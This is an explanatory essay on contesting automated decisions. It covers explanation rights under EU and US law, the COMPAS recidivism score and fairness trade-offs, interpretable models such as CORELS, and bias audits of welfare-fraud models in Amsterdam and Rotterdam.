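Even if the lender disclosed the counterfactual about the district, the applicant could not tell why the district mattered. People there may repay less often, the district may be a proxy for ethnicity, or both may be true, and the counterfactual would be the same in each case. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what a decision-maker believes, which may be false. They imagine someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. A lender with that belief could truthfully tell an applicant that a birthday in early January would have secured the loan.

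*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves this limit mathematically and illustrates it with a decision tree trained on data about German loan applicants. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be accepting the larger request rather than refusing the smaller one.

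They chose this applicant because the counterfactual was the closest they found for anyone the tree had refused. They also let the tree grow without a depth limit, and it was only 68 per cent accurate, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. The example therefore doesn't show how often a carefully built model behaves this way, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.

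The same limit applies to LIME and to anchors, which are sets of conditions that almost guarantee the same decision for similar applicants. When an explanation conflicts with a sound expectation, such as that a higher income should not hurt an application, it can reveal an error in how the model treats similar applicants, but it cannot show that the decision about this applicant was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The most straightforward is an error in the applicant's data that, when corrected, changes the result. A lender could hardly object to this evidence without casting doubt on its own model. Huang and Grote add that a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find such errors, and that the lender should instead ask applicants to check their records. The GDPR already gives people a right to see the personal data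 a company holds about them.

An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model did not use. For example, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could produce early drafts.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers at the start of training. If 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve, at least 40 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. This shows the outcome depended partly on chance, which seems a good reason for a person to review it. It is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because the 60 models that refused may be right.

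### The rights in force

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court ruled in 2025 that it does contain one, and two newer EU laws contain similar rights.

| Law | Decisions covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026 |
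| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act, with legal or similarly significant effects | Originally 2 August 2026 |

The GDPR right is broader than its wording suggests. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower bar, requiring only that automated processing play some part. Borrowers can ask for an explanation of the processing's logic, its risks and its effect on the decision, give their own view, and request a review. The directive covers consumer credit, so it would probably not help someone refused an ordinary phone contract.

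Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring. Article 86 matters more in areas such as recruitment.

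The start date of the right to an explanation has become less clear. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not obviously cover it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III. Until a court or regulator decides, a company could argue that the right does not yet apply in practice.

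The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this duty as applying even when a lender says its model is too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the duty remains. Colorado will also require explanations of consequential automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

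### Whether explanation methods can meet these duties

According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply with the law without giving customers anything they can use. Developers designed these explanation methods for their own work, and in earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, even lawyers were unsure what to make of the results. Górski therefore thinks companies should justify a decision by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and showing how the decision follows from them. A judge who relies on an expert's opinion must do more than report that an expert gave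 one, although nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired while deciding the case. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

This would probably be more useful to most customers than a list of feature credits. But a company could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why its model refused someone. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts and would need additional safeguards. CK had received an explanation that was readable and apparently false. The Court's phrase "actually applied" rules out such an explanation, so a justification would still have to accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

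Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, would instead let applicants put their own questions to the model. The applicant in the example could ask what the model would decide for someone with the same income, job and debts in a different district. Companies would have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or infer private information. Huang and Grote also recommend caseworkers to help people decide what to ask, which would add to the cost.

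Such access would make a misleading explanation easier to detect, though it would not by itself prove that a refusal was wrong. CK could have entered the data that Dun & Bradstreet said it had used and checked whether the model still rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

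## The COMPAS recidivism score and the argument for interpretable models

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Judges and officials in the United States use its scores in decisions about bail and parole. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Defendants cannot check the formula behind their scores, just as CK could not check the formula that lost her a phone contract.

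Northpointe (now Equivant), the maker of COMPAS, bases the scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race, but ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that they include whether a parent has ever been in prison.

### A formula that is secret rather than complicated

People often cite COMPAS as a black box, but there is no sign that it is a neural network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who defends readable models, explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Its documentation describes the score for violent crime as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and scales for violence, work and education, and past failures to comply with court orders or supervision. Rudin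 thinks people could understand the model if Northpointe disclosed it, so its opacity, in Burrell's terms, is mainly secrecy.

COMPAS became the main example in this debate because it affects people's liberty and because outsiders could test its results, though not its formula. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), secret risk scores had already led to several lawsuits when ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016. ProPublica also published its data, which many researchers have used since.

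Secrecy can prevent people from correcting even a simple mistake. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes how Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a COMPAS score based on a wrong entry. He noticed the error only after the decision, and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Such errors are probably common. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, about three quarters of questionnaires with 137 answers will contain at least one error.

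### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. Its figures for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
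|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, past crimes, the current charge and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score.

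Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the accusation of bias and objects that the error rates do not account for the groups' different rates of reoffending. Northpointe preferred to ask whether a medium or high score means the same thing for both groups. The last row of the table suggests that it roughly does.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that the dataset included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised.

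### Why the error rates had to differ

Both sides could be right about their own measure, because the two measures conflict whenever groups have different base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who are rearrested. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of rearrested people whom the score did not flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people not rearrested whom it did flag. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested.

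In a group of N people, the score correctly flags N · p · (1 − FNR). For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by N · (1 − p), the number who are not rearrested, gives the equation in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

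If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a score misses 40 per cent of the people who are rearrested in each group, and 60 per cent of those it flags are rearrested:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
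| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

Wrongly flagging another 80 people in group B would equalise the false positive rates. But then only half of the people flagged in group B would be rearrested, compared with 60 per cent in group A, so a judge would have reason to treat the same score differently depending on the group.

The equation also shows that the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found. The false positive rate was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would be about 27 per cent.

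Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They require a given score to mean the same probability in both groups, and the average score to be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and among people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies equally to a judge's own estimates, so replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not remove the conflict.

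This weakens ProPublica's case but doesn't prove Northpointe's. Chouldechova shows that if high scores lead to harsher penalties, a higher false positive rate means harsher treatment, on average, for Black defendants who would not have reoffended. The base rates also measure arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the label contains that bias, and a score can have equal predictive value for both groups by reproducing it.

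### Whether COMPAS depends on race

ProPublica's statistical model seemed to show that race mattered even among people with similar ages and records. Rudin and colleagues challenged this by trying to reconstruct part of the formula. According to the documentation, the score falls in a straight line with age, and only age and age at first arrest can lower it. First-time defendants with no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, and these scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data the line bends, with each year of age lowering the general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that.

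They subtracted this curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from their other data. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly, reducing one model's typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS probably depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

Their main criticism is that ProPublica wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published model actually puts defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but this causes a similar problem because the model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, while COMPAS does not. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the model could attribute an effect of age to race.

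The reconstruction is uncertain too, because Rudin and colleagues lacked the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder. They suggest that COMPAS may rely on questions about poverty, such as how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. Such answers could be proxies for race. Northpointe could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the formula.

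### Rudin's argument

ProPublica had in effect explained COMPAS by fitting a second model to its scores. Rudin sees a general problem with such post-hoc explanations, which is that the second model can predict the scores well while using different features from the original. Its explanation for a high risk score might even be "because they are black" when the original model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

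Rudin starts by arguing that if a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and its reader cannot tell when. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

The dilemma is a good argument against methods that imitate a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of a single decision. In the loan example, "Without the debts, the score would be 30" was exactly true of the bank's model, but that sentence could not replace the model. Rudin instead objects to such counterfactuals because the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

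Advocates of interpretable models also argue that a black box is often unnecessary. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this should happen when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical features have different outcomes. No model can predict all of those outcomes correctly. Complicated models tend to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases, so developers have to use simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Simple functions can also closely approximate many complicated ones. The argument therefore depends on having enough noise and a type of simple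 model flexible enough to approximate complicated ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs of the link between noise and large sets of good models only for specific cases, and says that large sets tend to go together with simple, accurate models.

Practical evidence also suggests that interpretable models can match black boxes. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and that a team including Rudin won a prize with an additive model. When Rudin's group predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could read the logistic regression models, so they spotted problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

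Another difficulty for explanations is that there are many good models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of them, and that another training run could have produced a model that works quite differently. A readable model is also only one of many, but Rudin considers this variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

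Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

### Three rules compared with COMPAS

COMPAS is a good test of the claim, because ProPublica's data let researchers train a simple model for the same task. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. One of its lists for predicting a new arrest within two years is:

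1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The prediction is yes for a 22-year-old with two prior offences and no for a 30-year-old with the same record.

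CORELS looks for the list d that minimises

(share of training cases that d gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules in d)

Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least one training case in 200 to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates, for each unfinished list, the best result any continuation could achieve. If that is no better than the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that no list made from the available conditions does better on the training data than the best one it found.

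The researchers split 6,907 records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after training it on the other nine. On average, the lists were right in 66.5 per cent of cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent. This difference is much smaller than the variation between parts. Random forests and other more complicated methods were not significantly better than the lists.

This comparison favours CORELS a little, because it learned from Broward County's records, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use across the country. Reducing COMPAS's ten scores to yes or no also discards information. Even so, the other 130 or so questions seem to add little to predicting arrests. Neither method is very accurate, given that predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time.

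### From a readable rule to less bias

Transparency by design might also reduce inherited bias. Someone who can read a model can see which features it uses and notice any proxies. Defendants, lawyers and researchers can then object to a feature, and developers can remove it or switch to a model that is about as accurate without it. Readers can also see which factors a model leaves out. For example, COMPAS's risk scores ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

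The many-models argument makes the last step more plausible. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) observes that fairness and privacy can vary a lot among equally accurate models. Developers can therefore search among them for a fairer one. In *Predictive Power at What Cost*, Jabri (2019) found that data about defendants' neighbourhoods in Broward County barely improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gaps in risk scores and false positive rates, so developers could remove it with little loss of accuracy. One can discover this by training a model with and without the feature, even if the model is a black box, but outsiders first need to know that the model uses the feature.

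The researchers also ran CORELS with race among the available features. None of the best lists used race, but they still had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white defendants, similar to COMPAS. The reason is visible in the rules, which use age and prior offences. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Rudin and colleagues found that age alone could produce such a gap, since a rule that predicted an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under had a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants.

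If police have watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the number of prior offences partly measures policing, and readers can't tell from the rule how much. Removing this feature would also make the predictions worse, and without both age and criminal history there might be no useful predictors left. Rudin and colleagues reply that people can at least debate a rule they can read, and that a judge who decides without any score is a black box too. This is a fair defence of transparency, but it doesn't show that transparency reduces bias. To reduce bias, somebody has to find the proxy, agree that it is unfair and accept less accurate predictions after removing it, as Amsterdam later tried to do with a readable model for welfare applications.

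### Images, language, gaming and trade secrets

The argument from noise applies only to some tasks. If a photograph contains a chair, the label "chair" is correct, and complicated networks have an advantage. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and claims only that they have made little difference to noisy problems such as predicting crime. For images, Rudin had earlier favoured networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from training, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and add up the similarities to reach an answer. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

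Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that language models have made Rudin's advice outdated, since "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts such as an applicant's income and employment status from documents, but not to make the decision. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then work out whether the applicant is eligible for a benefit, and a language model would put the result into words. The applicant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to translate text into the diagram's variables. The network would flag contradictory facts but could miss a misreading that fit the other facts.

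In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) also reject a return to traditional simple models and would instead build neural networks that are interpretable from the start. This keeps Rudin's principle but requires a broader idea of what counts as an interpretable model.

Another worry is that people will game a rule once they know it. Rudin replies that this usually means the rule is badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, the things people do to raise it should also make them more creditworthy. This argument is persuasive for the CORELS list, because nobody can change their age or erase past offences. By contrast, defendants can lie in answer to many of COMPAS's questions even without knowing the formula. The argument is less persuasive for fraud detection, because cheats who know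 which details attract attention can change them and go on cheating.

Companies also argue that they need trade secrets to recover the cost of developing a model. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable to protect years of work like Northpointe's, but say that courts no longer need such products because academics can supply equally accurate models for free. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum to release a model to the public, and concedes that strict transparency rules could discourage companies from developing some useful products.

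Interpretable models were still hard to sell in late 2026. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says that lawmakers could require interpretable models wherever such models perform as well as black boxes, but that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions people can apply in their heads.

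## Amsterdam's interpretable welfare model and the bias it inherited

The three CORELS rules are easy to read, yet they wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, an interpretable model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city left out nationality, sex and other protected characteristics, tested for bias, and corrected the model. It abandoned Smart Check in November 2023, after a pilot in which the corrected model wrongly flagged different groups than the original had.

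A model can inherit bias from its labels, from the choice of people in its training data, and from features that act as proxies. In one clear example, researchers traced bias in a US health-care score to its label and showed that changing the label removed most of the bias.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

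The score did not use race, but among patients at its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the label, because the developers had trained the model to predict what a patient's care would cost in the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But cost was a poor proxy for medical need, since care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination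 by doctors.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models that differed only in their label, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

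| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health, which the test measured. But the features and the training procedure stayed the same, so the experiment is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

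The researchers found the fault by comparing scores with patients' health, without needing to understand the model's internal computation. A readable model of cost could have had the same fault, and its curves might have looked sensible to someone who didn't question the label. Human review did not help much. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those among them with the worst predicted health.

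### Samples and proxies

A model can also inherit bias when every label is correct, if the people in the training data are unrepresentative. Suppose that 10 per cent of welfare applicants in each of two groups, A and B, have made a serious mistake. Caseworkers investigate 20 people from group A, all on strong grounds, and 50 from group B on weaker grounds, and find 8 mistakes in each group. Among those investigated, the mistake rate is 40 per cent for group A and 16 per cent for group B. A model trained on these records would probably learn that people like those in group A are riskier.

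Leaving group membership out of the features does not solve this, because other features can be proxies for it, as with prior offences in COMPAS. Kusner and Loftus warn in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that removing every such feature may leave developers with no data.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with errors. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

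The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose score is a sum of curves that people can read. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers avoided postcodes because these can be proxies for ethnicity. The model flagged applications with a score above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, says that one employee then checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

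Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation that audited the model, notes two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively, and more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

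In late 2021 the city presented the model to its Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The developers removed age and some other features but continued the project.

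### Four measures of unfairness

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants using four measures. In the formulas, TP is the number of people the model correctly flagged, FP is the number it wrongly flagged, and TN is the number it correctly did not flag.

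| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The false positive share is the chance that the model wrongly flags a member of the group. The false positive rate, as with COMPAS, is that chance among only the people the model should not have flagged. The false discovery rate is the chance that a flag is wrong.

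The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The same conflict between fairness measures arose with COMPAS. The percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical, since calculating it requires checking only the flagged applications. But it does not account for how many people in each group have done nothing to warrant investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent without changing the labels, then among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, the model would still have flagged 34 per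 cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch.

By the city's own measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers and found roughly the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' bias, though their choices may still have caused its own. If caseworkers investigated non-Dutch applicants only on stronger grounds, as with group A in the example, a larger share of the non-Dutch cases in the records would contain mistakes. That would fit both patterns, but nobody has shown that it happened. The model's bias could also have come from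 biased judgements about which cases had been worth investigating.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not. It gave less weight to all other applicants.

Suppose the records contain 500 people from each group, and 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. A common method chooses the weights so that the label is equally frequent in both groups:

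| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 200 × 1.25 = 250 | 300 × 0.83 = 250 |
| Non-Western | 300 × 0.83 = 250 | 200 × 1.25 = 250 |

During training, the computer multiplies each case's error by its weight. Nationality is still not one of the model's inputs. The weights weaken the association between the label and features that are more common among non-Western applicants, which changes the score of everyone who has those features.

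Reweighting does not correct any labels. If investigators wrongly judged some non-Western applicants, those judgements stay in the data with less influence, as do the correct ones. If applicants in one group did make mistakes more often, reweighting obscures a real difference. The city could not tell from the records which was the case.

On the 2021–22 applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Mathematical proofs only rule out equality on all the measures at once, and a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed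 to increase another.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. The growing gap for parents supports his concern by showing that a correction for one group can harm another that nobody is checking.

### The pilot and the reversal

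In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Reweighting alone does not explain the reversal. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally, and the correction had not targeted sex. The new applicants, or how staff judged them, may have been different.

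Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. If the model made more mistakes than this, chance would be a less likely explanation.

The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low because the training data contained so many cases worth investigating. If half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating and the score is a probability, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7 in 100 new applications are worth investigating and nothing else differs, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.096 to 1, a probability of roughly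 9 per cent. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the gaps between groups.

Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports says the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam, in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports also says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, people reviewed the same applications. If they did not, the city could only compare the model with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, and neither claim about its performance would be very secure.

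The project's managers wanted another year of testing. But the city could not rule out discrimination, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €535,000.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam had used a much less readable model to choose about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate each year. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 features, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

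Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material for an audit. Rotterdam eventually released the code and the model file but refused to release the training data. It sent charts of the data instead. The journalists found that the chart file also contained real, partly anonymised records, which the city had included by accident.

With the model and the records, the journalists could test the effect of a feature without understanding the trees. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. This tested controlled statistical parity, which requires people who differ only in group membership to be equally likely to be flagged. Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but almost 0.02 higher in this test, so other features had partly hidden the effect of sex. When the journalists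 gave everyone poor Dutch skills, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when everyone spoke Dutch well. Rotterdam later acknowledged that its language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migration background.

However, the journalists did not have the labels that Amsterdam's audit had, so they could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged women or migrants. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the totals showed which groups the model wrongly flagged, which the model's curves alone could not have shown.

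### What people gained from a readable model

Smart Check was easier to scrutinise because it was readable. The city disclosed the model and its documentation as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked, and journalists could construct a hypothetical applicant and see how the model scored each characteristic. But a city could be equally open about a black box, and Amsterdam's confidence that it had built a fair system probably made it more willing to disclose the model.

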